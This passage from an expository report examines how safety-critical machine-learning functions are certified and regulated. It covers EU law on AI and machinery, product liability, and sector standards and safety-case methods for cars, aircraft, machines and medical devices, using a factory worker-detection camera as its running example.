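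*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that, for cars that drive themselves while a human stands ready to take over, the older standards do not provide a way to convert the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the learned component. The newer guidance for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, assumes this conversion has already been done. In the factory, the equivalent would be a standard that explained how to test the camera against a permitted rate of misses, but not how to derive that rate from the risk to the workers.

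### What a "white box" gives an assessor

Winter and colleagues agree that developers cannot simply transfer the established certification procedures for software to learned models. But they call these models white boxes because an assessor can trace every step, and they think this is what makes certification possible. With a true black box, an assessor could only feed in inputs and observe outputs. Without some knowledge of the function inside, the assessor could not assume that two nearly identical images produce similar results, and would have to test every possible image.

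They also distrust the usual alternative, a system that explains its own decisions. People often justify a decision afterwards with reasons that did not cause it, and a machine could produce equally convincing and false explanations. The warning is fair, because an assessor who accepted the camera's explanation that it had "looked for a head and shoulders" would need separate evidence that it had done so.

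With access to the model, an assessor can confirm that the weights installed at the factory are the ones the laboratory tested. After an accident, investigators can run the recorded image through the model and reproduce the miss exactly. Ordinary software methods still apply to the code around the network, and they matter there. Khlaaf mentions a case in which an invalid numerical value in such code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

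Access to a network's weights lets researchers prove some of its properties mathematically. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Reluplex, which researchers used to prove ten properties of early networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it suits only small networks.

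An assessor cannot learn from any of this whether the camera will recognise the next crouching worker. The assessor can follow millions of multiplications to the answer "clear" and still have no reason to think it right. Winter and colleagues deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition of a white box, and their certification procedure accordingly relies on showing statistically that the model meets a minimum performance.

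Some learned functions do have a complete specification. In the collision-avoidance work, engineers had already computed the right advice for each encounter on a grid of possible situations, and the network only had to reproduce it. The lack of a complete specification is therefore a problem with perception tasks more than with neural networks in general.

The severity of a possible failure also matters. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown learned functions to be compatible with conventional aviation methods up to level C, the middle of the five levels, in selected uses such as classifying runway signs. Above that level, Christensen and colleagues judge standard verification methods insufficient. Conventional methods don't cover the factory's camera for two reasons: it has no table of right answers, and a single miss can kill.

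## Legal norms: what the law demands of safety-critical machine learning

If the older standards cover learned functions only in part, legislators can write binding requirements that fit those functions better. A factory that has written a voluntary standard into its contract for the camera can sue if the manufacturer doesn't meet it. But the worker beside the robot has no such contract, and another factory may buy a cheaper camera that meets no standard.

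A statute imposes the same duty on every manufacturer. A product that fails its requirements may not go on sale, and authorities can order a recall or impose a fine. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A breach can also help an injured person win compensation.

### From essential requirement to CE mark

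EU product laws mostly follow one model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is a typical example and covers the factory's robot and camera. The model has five steps:

1. Legislators write essential requirements, which are mandatory safety aims with little technical detail. In the Machinery Regulation they fill Annex III.
2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which supply the detail, such as dimensions and test methods.
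3. The Commission cites each finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows a cited standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.
4. The manufacturer completes a conformity assessment, which for some products must involve an outside organisation called a notified body. It then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark.
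5. Every member state must let the product in. Authorities can still inspect it later and have it withdrawn or recalled.

A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but it must then show in another way that its product meets the law. The maker of a light curtain can follow a settled standard and run the tests it prescribes, but the camera's maker is worse off. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of about 670 older machinery standards for use under the new regulation. The Commission will add restrictions to standards that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. An older standard could therefore support a presumption that the camera's wiring meets the law, but not that its neural network does.

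The presumption also depends on the standard remaining adequate. At the same meeting, France objected to the harmonised standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing accidents in which the mowers overturned. France also warned that a draft revision of the main international standard on machine safety would allow alternatives to physical guards where the regulation requires guards. The law prevails in such a conflict, so a manufacturer that followed the standard would have to change its machine.

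### Is the camera a high-risk system?

The AI Act reserves its most detailed product requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
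- That law requires an outside body to assess the product.

Annex III of the Act separately classifies certain uses as high-risk, whatever product they are in. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as safety components in critical infrastructure and software that sorts job applications.

The camera meets the first condition because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Since July 2026, the Act has excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters like convenience, automation or quality control, so a second camera that only checks the robot's welds would not count. Selling the person detector as a productivity aid would not exempt it, because a system still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety.

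The second condition is harder to apply. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of machinery that always need outside assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the camera learned during training but the developer then froze its weights.

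Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that frozen networks are included because their behaviour came from learning and is hard to predict. The ordinary meaning of the words suggests otherwise, since a function that gives the same output for the same image year after year is not evolving. Intertek also sells assessments, so it would gain from the broader reading. But its reading fits the danger better, because a camera with a frozen network can miss a crouching worker just as easily as one that keeps learning.

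Official guidance has not settled the matter. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that in October 2026 the editors of the official guide had still not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions. The official guide will not be binding.

Under either reading, the camera's maker needs a notified body at least until a harmonised standard covers the camera's learned function. The regulation's second list includes protective devices that detect the presence of people, and manufacturers of these may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, as the European Commission minutes confirm. Once such standards cover the learned function, the maker of a frozen camera could put it on sale without an outside examination if the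 narrower reading is right.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must meet them. The table shows how they apply to the camera, although under a 2026 amendment they will apply to it through the Machinery Regulation.

| Article | Duty of the provider | What it could mean for the camera |
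|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and test against thresholds fixed in advance | Set a maximum miss rate before testing, and plan for workers who climb the fence |
| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting | Include crouching workers, the night shift and the factory's overalls |
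| 11, documentation | Prepare a technical file before sale and keep it current | Describe the design, the training and the test results |
| 12, logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Record each stop and each change of classification |
| 13, instructions | Declare the accuracy and the conditions that may lower it | Warn that misses become more common at dusk |
| 14, human oversight | Let people monitor the system, override it and stop it | Fit a stop button and warn supervisors about over-reliance |
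| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and keep it throughout the system's life | Stop the arm if the image fails, and resist tampering |

These duties fit learned functions much better than the older rules for code do. Article 10 covers the data from which a learned function gets its behaviour, and Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Testing against a probabilistic threshold means accepting that the system will sometimes be wrong and measuring how often, which the established rules for safety software do not require.

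The Act, however, sets no limit on how many workers the camera may miss. The older standard's SIL 2 would require it to miss fewer than one approach in ten million, but under Article 9 its provider could set a threshold of one in a thousand, pass its own test and argue that the threshold was appropriate. A notified body or an authority could disagree, but it would have no figure in the Act to cite.

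The law's lack of a specific figure is defensible, because no single figure could suit a robot arm, a lift and a cancer scan, and the EU model leaves such detail to standards. But the protection then depends on those standards setting actual thresholds. If a standard only required providers to choose a suitable threshold, providers would still be deciding for themselves what is acceptable.

The text also does not specify who decides which risks are acceptable, the question that divided commentators on the 2021 proposal. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risks must be "judged to be acceptable". In practice, therefore, the provider makes that judgement first.

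Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which works better for some systems than others. A radiologist can reject a mark that software puts on a scan if she has the time. But when a camera that should stop a machine fails to detect a worker, a supervisor can't intervene before the machine hits them. For fast protective functions like this, Article 14 adds little beyond the stop button that machines already have.

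### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

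The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, which already included cars, aircraft and trains, the requirements take effect only when lawmakers write them into the sector's own rules. The Act's main technical requirements therefore do not apply directly to most of the vehicles, aircraft and industrial machines in which a learned function could kill someone.

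The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give protection consistent with the Act's. The wording for aviation is weaker, because the Commission must only take the Act's requirements "into account" whenever it adopts rules on AI safety components, and it has no deadline.

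Medical devices stay in Section A, so a program that marks suspected tumours will face the Act directly from August 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where the medical device rules already give equivalent protection, and it can then exempt the devices from the matching parts of the Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, alongside machinery.

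Older designs get a long exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without meeting them. A private clinic could buy a scan reader in 2035 that never had to comply, provided the model was first sold before August 2028 and its design had not changed significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redoing old work, but gives them a reason to avoid significant changes to an ageing model.

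Machines will still be regulated in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (European Commission, 2021) shows that one of the Commission's concerns when it proposed the regulation was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

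Annex III of the regulation sets specific duties for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The system must also allow recording of data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those data for a year. These duties restrict what the arm may do but set no maximum rate at which the camera may miss someone.

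### Rules in other countries

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act's product rules, and what a developer must prove depends on the sector. Car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. Its standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A company can therefore sell a learned driving function without first showing NHTSA how often the function fails to detect pedestrians, although states may require permits for driverless cars.

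The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, certifies an aircraft's design before the aircraft enters service. The Food and Drug Administration reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before sale, often by comparing them with a device already on the market. It has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. The same kind of network could therefore undergo close examination before it is used in a cockpit but no review before it is used in a car.

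Many countries outside the United States approve car models under a UN agreement and accept one another's approvals. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver attends to something else. A UN working party sent a much broader regulation on automated driving forward for adoption in January 2026. It is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

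Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer than the EU's AI Act to specifying how well a system must perform. Ministers may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles used in that test must aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". The company responsible for the system is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Regulators will still have to turn the "careful and competent" standard into a measurable crash rate, which is hard because careful drivers rarely crash.

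Some national standards in China are legally binding, and a car that fails them cannot go on sale. Three of them, on cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders for automated driving, have applied to new models since 1 January 2026. Binding standards remove the gap between a vague statute and a voluntary standard, but they also prevent manufacturers from reaching the same safety in another way, which could matter in a field where methods change every year.

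### Liability after an accident

Suppose the arm strikes a worker at dusk. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. The manufacturer is liable without proof of negligence, but the worker must still prove that the camera was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is difficult because the worker would have to explain what went wrong among millions of weights.

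Safety law lightens the worker's burden of proof. If he shows that the camera breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm he suffered, the court must presume that the camera was defective. For example, if the law required representative data and the manufacturer had trained the network only on daylight images, the worker could rely on that breach. He could not rely on a missing postal address on the housing, even though that is also a breach, because the address rule is not meant to prevent injuries like his.

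Courts will also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence they have ordered it to produce. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

Breaking a voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption, though it may still serve as evidence. Compliance does not give the manufacturer a general defence either. A camera with a CE mark and a certificate can still be defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The worker can therefore argue that the camera was unsafe, even if the certificate helps the manufacturer argue that it broke no rule.

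Postponing the AI rules temporarily weakens this link. A camera sold in 2027 cannot breach data requirements that take effect in August 2028, so an injured worker would have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own requirements or on another presumption.

### One law for all sectors, or one for each

Negotiators had expected to agree on the 2026 amendment in late April. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), disagreement over the product laws in Annex I delayed them. They disagreed over whether one law should govern AI in every product or each sector's law should deal with it.

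Supporters of sector rules can argue that machinery specialists understand stopping distances and guards, and that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two laws about one camera. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation cites possible overlap as a reason for moving machinery out of Section A of the AI Act's list of product laws. Yet the same preamble describes the Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them". Both statements can be true if the procedures overlap, for example through separate files and assessments, but the safety requirements do not. However, the Act already let manufacturers of Section A products combine their paperwork, so overlap alone is a fairly weak reason for the move.

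The argument for a single law is that it would keep requirements consistent. A company might sell nearly the same person detector for a forklift, a car and a hospital robot, and under sector rules each version could have to meet different requirements from different dates. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that moving machinery to sector rules has left workers' protection unsettled until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. In their example, the driver and safety representative have no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

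Ståhl and Romani's charge of delay is only partly fair, because the rules for medical devices, which stayed under the Act, start on the same day. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty also addresses some of the forklift problem, if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But that duty exists to let authorities check compliance, and it gives the driver no right to see the data. Their argument that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee is stronger. During the transition, manufacturers of machinery may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity. But until the Commission writes the new requirements, there are no AI requirements for that presumption to cover, and the Act will not automatically fill the gap if the Commission is late.

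The legal scholar Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the EU overregulates high-risk AI. She considers the amendment mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to buy time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions, which is close to what she objects to.

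The European Commission maintains that most AI systems pose little or no risk and that existing laws do not deal adequately with the rest. Its examples, a hiring decision and an application for benefits, have little to do with physical safety. For functions that can kill, competent safety engineers already do much of what Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act require: they analyse hazards, document the design, test before sale and warn users about limits. The rules on data and logs add work, but a manufacturer could hardly claim to know that its camera was safe if it had not checked whether the training images resembled the factory where the camera would be used.

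Raposo's complaint is stronger where it concerns requirements that add cost without adding safety. A small company may have to prepare for requirements whose technical details don't exist yet, and the amendment's preamble acknowledges that late standards made the burden heavier than expected. Postponing the requirements gives the company more time, but the company will still need a threshold to test against.

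## Technical standards for learned functions in cars, aircraft, machines and medicine

Most laws on safety-critical machine learning leave thresholds and test methods to technical standards. Standards bodies and regulators have written or drafted guidance on learned functions for cars, aircraft, machines and medical devices. Much of it is useful on data and documentation, but very little sets a numerical threshold that a learned function must meet.

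### What a standard can require

A management-system standard applies to a company. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, requires a company that develops or uses AI to assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. If the camera's maker meets this standard, the factory knows that the maker is well organised, but not whether the camera is good, because the maker could sell both good and bad cameras under the same certificate.

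A process standard applies to the development of a particular product. It might require a second person to check the labels, or bar the team that trains the network from seeing the test images. An assessor can confirm both from records. Such steps prevent mistakes like the duplicated recordings that spoiled the research on premature birth. But a team can follow every step and still overlook a posture such as crouching.

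Some standards specify a property of the finished product, for example that a robot arm must stop if its camera's image freezes. An assessor can test that by unplugging the camera. Others set a minimum performance requirement. This is a measurable threshold derived from a risk analysis, and the developer must show that the product meets it.

Light curtains have long had a test of this last sort. A tester passes a rod of a specified thickness through the beams, and the curtain must react wherever the rod enters. The rod can represent any finger or arm of that thickness, because anything solid interrupts a beam. Testing the camera with a dummy would not show that it detects every worker, since the network may recognise the dummy and miss a person standing in the same spot. A performance standard for the camera would have to specify a range of people, postures and lighting, and the number of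 misses it permits.

A passed performance test comes closest to what the worker needs to know, but it covers only conditions like those tested. Process records show how the developers chose those conditions. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, observes that methods of assurance check different things about different objects, such as an organisation, an application or a single piece of engineering work. A strict audit of the camera's maker therefore cannot replace a test of the camera.

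### Functional safety guidance for every sector

ISO and IEC published their first document on AI in functional safety, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements for products. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report classifies uses of AI along two axes, one of which is the usage level, or what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

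| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | The camera stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions about its function | A network warns of a dirty lens |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that stops the arm |
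| B2 | A development tool, with no automatic decision-making | An AI tool suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network slows the arm as people approach, so the light curtain has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network on a separate computer counts finished parts |

The other axis is the technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods as well as those standards. Nobody has identified additional methods that would be sufficient for Class III.

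The camera is at level A1. It is not in Class I, because it has no complete specification of a person. It belongs in Class II if its developers can find enough extra methods to show that it is safe, and in Class III if they can't. Choosing between Class II and Class III therefore requires an answer to the factory's question.

Two German occupational safety researchers, Steimers and Bömer, made a similar criticism of a draft. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, was published by KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation. They objected that the class depends only on compliance with functional safety standards, even though the report was written because those standards don't address AI, and that the usage level ignores how dangerous the whole system is. For example, a camera guarding an arm that could kill has the same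 usage level, A1, as a camera guarding one that could only bruise.

Engineers still use IEC 61508 to set the safety integrity level from the risk, which partly answers the objection about danger. The objection about classes is harder to answer. Steimers and Bömer suggested using the draft's own list of risk factors, such as the complexity of the surroundings. The published report calls those factors highly relevant to the classification, but its definition of Class I still refers to existing standards.

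The report is more practical about architecture. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, summarise three arrangements that it suggests, which engineers can combine:

- A conventional backup takes over when a check detects unsafe conditions. At the robot, a laser scanner could stop the arm if the camera's image became too dark.
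- A conventional supervisor limits what the AI can do, for example by capping the arm's speed whatever the camera reports.
- Several learned models vote on the answer.

Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to a ship taking on compressed hydrogen. Existing sensors show only the current concentration of gas. In a leak, one learned model estimates the leak rate and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds, so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional shutdown still triggers when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The researchers trained and tested the models on measurements from a rectangular channel because they knew of no open data from the relevant space in a ship.

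They place their system at level D, which seems too lenient. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecast seems to fit that description because it is meant to let operators avoid the shutdown. Level D assumes that the AI has no effect on the safety function, so an assessor would have less reason to ask what happens when operators delay acting because a forecast is reassuring.

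Keeping AI outside the safety function also has limits. The design works on the ship because a simple sensor can detect excess hydrogen. It would work at the robot if the factory kept the light curtain instead of replacing it with the camera. Flehmig and colleagues note that a conventional controller may not reliably handle data such as images. A driverless car has no simple sensor that can distinguish a child from a plastic bag, so its learned perception usually has to be part of the safety function.

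ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for the German version, Part 1 sets out requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2, a parallel project at DIN, gives guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and ISO/IEC closed comments on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October 2026. The work has been slow. *AI at work* (2021) listed TR 5469 as a proposal in August 2021, and the report appeared more than two years later.

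### Cars

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that cause harm even though nothing has broken. Simkin (2021) summarises its scope as unreasonable risk from an inadequate specification of what the vehicle should do, or from inadequate performance by the parts that do it. The Tempe crash involved both, because the specification made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and the system's classification of the pedestrian was unstable.

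The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian uses a crossing by day, and tests show that the car brakes | Low sun hides a pedestrian, and engineers have seen the car fail to brake |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested the car in light hail, but it would cope | Nobody has thought of a pedestrian carrying a mirror, and the car would not brake |

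Developers reduce known hazards by improving the function or restricting its use, for instance by switching it off when the sun is low. They look for unknown hazards through road trials, simulation and analysis, and treat any they find as known. They cannot count the unknown hazards that remain, so they estimate the remaining risk from how rarely new failures turn up and compare it with an acceptance criterion. The standard requires this criterion but lets the developer choose the figure.

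ISO/PAS 8800, published on 13 December 2024, directly addresses AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must convert into one or withdraw within six years. The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), covers safety requirements, architecture, data, testing and the argument that the system is safe. It covers data in unusual detail. Developers analyse how a dataset could make the car unsafe, write requirements for the dataset, design and build it, check that it meets the requirements and suits its purpose, and maintain it. For a pedestrian detector, developers might find that few images show wheelchair users and then require more such images.

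Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, found that car standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and the whole life cycle. Their survey appeared a month before ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses part of this gap. They also identified a problem that remains for any standard that would approve components separately. Carmakers often fine-tune a general-purpose network, meaning they train it further for a particular task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so earlier evidence about the network no longer holds for the version in the car.

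ISO's specification is already under revision. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new work items from ISO, IEC and ITU, includes February 2026 proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and a Part 2 on general requirements.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Like the UN regulation sent forward for adoption in January 2026, it requires a safety case. It lists hazards and topics that the safety case must address, from unusual road users to maintenance, and requires independent assessment. It prescribes no particular technology and sets no pass mark for driving performance.

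*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* compares these documents by which weaknesses of neural networks they cover. It lists UL 4600 as covering generalisation, computational efficiency and explainability, ISO/PAS 8800 as covering the first two but not explainability, and ISO 26262 as covering none of the weaknesses. The table records only whether a document addresses a topic, so a tick for generalisation does not mean that a neural network in a car meeting the standard will generalise well.

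### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work with people. According to Tan's summary, EASA's 2024 concept paper covers Level 1, in which AI assists a human, and Level 2, in which a human and AI work as a team. EASA subdivides each level by what the system does and how much authority the user keeps. A display that highlights the runway for a pilot would be at Level 1. EASA reserves Level 3 for more advanced automation, which the paper does not cover.

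The paper also sets out "learning assurance", a process for showing that training has produced an adequate model. Conventional development follows a V: engineers refine requirements on the way down to the code and test the results on the way up. EASA adds another descent and ascent in the middle, which makes a W. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the steps would be roughly these:

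1. Engineers derive requirements for the network and its data from the requirements for the aircraft, including the weather and the airports in which it must work.
2. They collect images and check them against the data requirements.
3. They choose a type of model and train it.
4. They test the trained model on images kept out of training.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store each weight with fewer digits.
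6. They test the converted model on that computer, because rounding the weights can change its answer on a borderline image.
7. They confirm that the data and tests really covered the requirements, and integrate the network with the rest of the aircraft.

A concept paper is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA began turning this work into rules by formally proposing detailed specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI. It planned to adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation later.

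Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are jointly writing the industry's own process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It will define a life cycle for machine-learning components that is also W-shaped. The standard was still a draft in October 2026, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026.

Tan also describes an alternative that specifies properties instead of steps. An initiative sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration produced three "overarching properties" for any aircraft product. *Intent* means the developers have defined the right behaviour, *correctness* means the product behaves as defined, and *innocuity* means anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. The report presenting them is not official guidance. The properties would let developers of learned functions use new methods, but intent is hard to show for a perception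 task because such a task has no complete specification.

### Medicine

IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, is a process standard for medical software. It divides software into three classes by the worst injury that a failure could contribute to, and Class C, the highest, covers death and serious injury. Developers must plan, specify, test and maintain the software, with more detailed design work in the higher classes. For a program that marks suspected tumours on scans, an assessor can use the standard to check how the company controls its code and handles reported faults, but compliance does not show how many tumours the program misses.

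ISO 14971 deals with the risk to patients. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risk, judges what remains and keeps collecting information after sale. For the scan reader, the harms include missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. Reducing one tends to increase the other, because a program that marks fainter shadows will miss fewer tumours but flag more healthy people for tests. The standard requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level.

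Standards bodies are adapting this method to machine learning in ISO/TS 24971-2, which does not replace ISO 14971. The final European draft from CEN/ISO gives examples of hazards specific to learned functions and covers bias, retraining and monitoring after sale.

The American, Canadian and British regulators also published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and an international forum of regulators issued its own ten in January 2025. The principles include using data that represent the intended patients, keeping test sets independent of training sets, giving users clear information and monitoring programs in service. Another is to favour measuring the clinician and the program together. If a radiologist dismisses most of the program's correct marks, its accuracy alone is a poor measure of the benefit to patients.

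The National Academies observe that leaving clinicians responsible for safety is generally inconsistent with how engineers treat many other safety-critical systems, which should be shown to comply before use and without relying on human intervention.

### Safety cases and AMLAS

The older functional safety standards let engineers satisfy an integrity level with different combinations of measures, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out. For learned functions, experts don't yet agree on which measures are sufficient. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will therefore need alternative safety arguments. It organises the evidence under ten headings, including data, security and human factors, and warns that following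 the guide may not be enough to comply with the law.

A safety case makes that argument explicit. It begins with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives developers a safety-case template for components trained by supervised learning. Imrie and colleagues describe its six stages, each of which contributes part of the argument. A failure at a late stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

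For the factory, the top claim might be that the camera detects people reliably enough for the arm to run without a fence, in this work area and under stated lighting. The six stages would support it as follows:

1. **Safety scope.** The camera has the right safety requirement: to miss fewer than one approach in ten million. The evidence is the hazard analysis for the arm.
2. **Machine-learning requirements.** Engineers have translated this into terms that suit a network. If a worker walks at 1.6 metres a second, and the camera and arm together need half a second to stop, the worker covers 0.8 metres in that time. The network must therefore recognise anyone at least 0.8 metres before they come within reach.
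3. **Data.** The images are relevant (taken with the same model of camera), accurate (a second person has checked the labels), balanced (the night shift is well represented) and complete (they include every expected posture and type of clothing).
4. **Learning.** The developers chose and trained the model with these requirements in mind, and a log records the alternatives they rejected.
5. **Verification.** A separate team has shown that the model meets the requirements on images that its developers never used.
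6. **Deployment.** The camera works with the real robot, and the rest of the system tolerates the errors that the developers recorded.

A reader can now dispute a specific claim. For example, if the factory has recently hired a wheelchair user and no image shows a wheelchair user, the claim that the data are complete is false, and every claim that depends on it needs review.

### When a safety case is persuasive but wrong

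The main objection to safety cases is that they can be persuasive without being sound. A company that must argue its product is safe will look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this bias.

The best-known example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

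Defenders reply that the Nimrod's engineers would have held that assumption with or without a safety case, and that a written argument at least lets someone else find the flaw. Haddon-Cave wanted such documents made shorter, clearer and focused on risk, not abandoned. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since proposed a stricter form, Assurance 2.0, in which developers must actively look for reasons why their claims might be false. UL 4600's list of topics also helps, because an assessor can see when a case omits one.

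The reply is convincing only if the reviewers are competent and free to reject the case. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave criticised for approving work without reading it properly.

Even a good review of the argument may also fail to test the safety requirements on which it rests. Developers using AMLAS assume that these requirements are correct and leave the evidence for them to the safety case for the whole system. Imrie and colleagues adapt the method to reinforcement learning and demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle. One of their requirements apparently tolerates a collision on one mission in ten. That is harmless in a simulation, but developers could carry an equally lax requirement for a real vehicle through all six stages and still produce a tidy argument. Tan makes the general point that a check can be sound against a written specification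 that fails to capture what people need.

### Where the sectors agree and differ

All four sectors expect developers to define a learned function's application domain, which is the range of conditions and inputs they intend it to handle. Car and aircraft engineers call the defined operating conditions the operational design domain. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain that a definition needs to include both the range of each condition and how the conditions interact. The account of interactions is often incomplete. For example, a camera might detect workers at dusk and workers in grey overalls, but miss workers in grey overalls at dusk.

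They propose deriving the domain from recorded data. For a new condition *x*, each recorded condition *i* gives a closeness αᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1, and a formula combines them:

α(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

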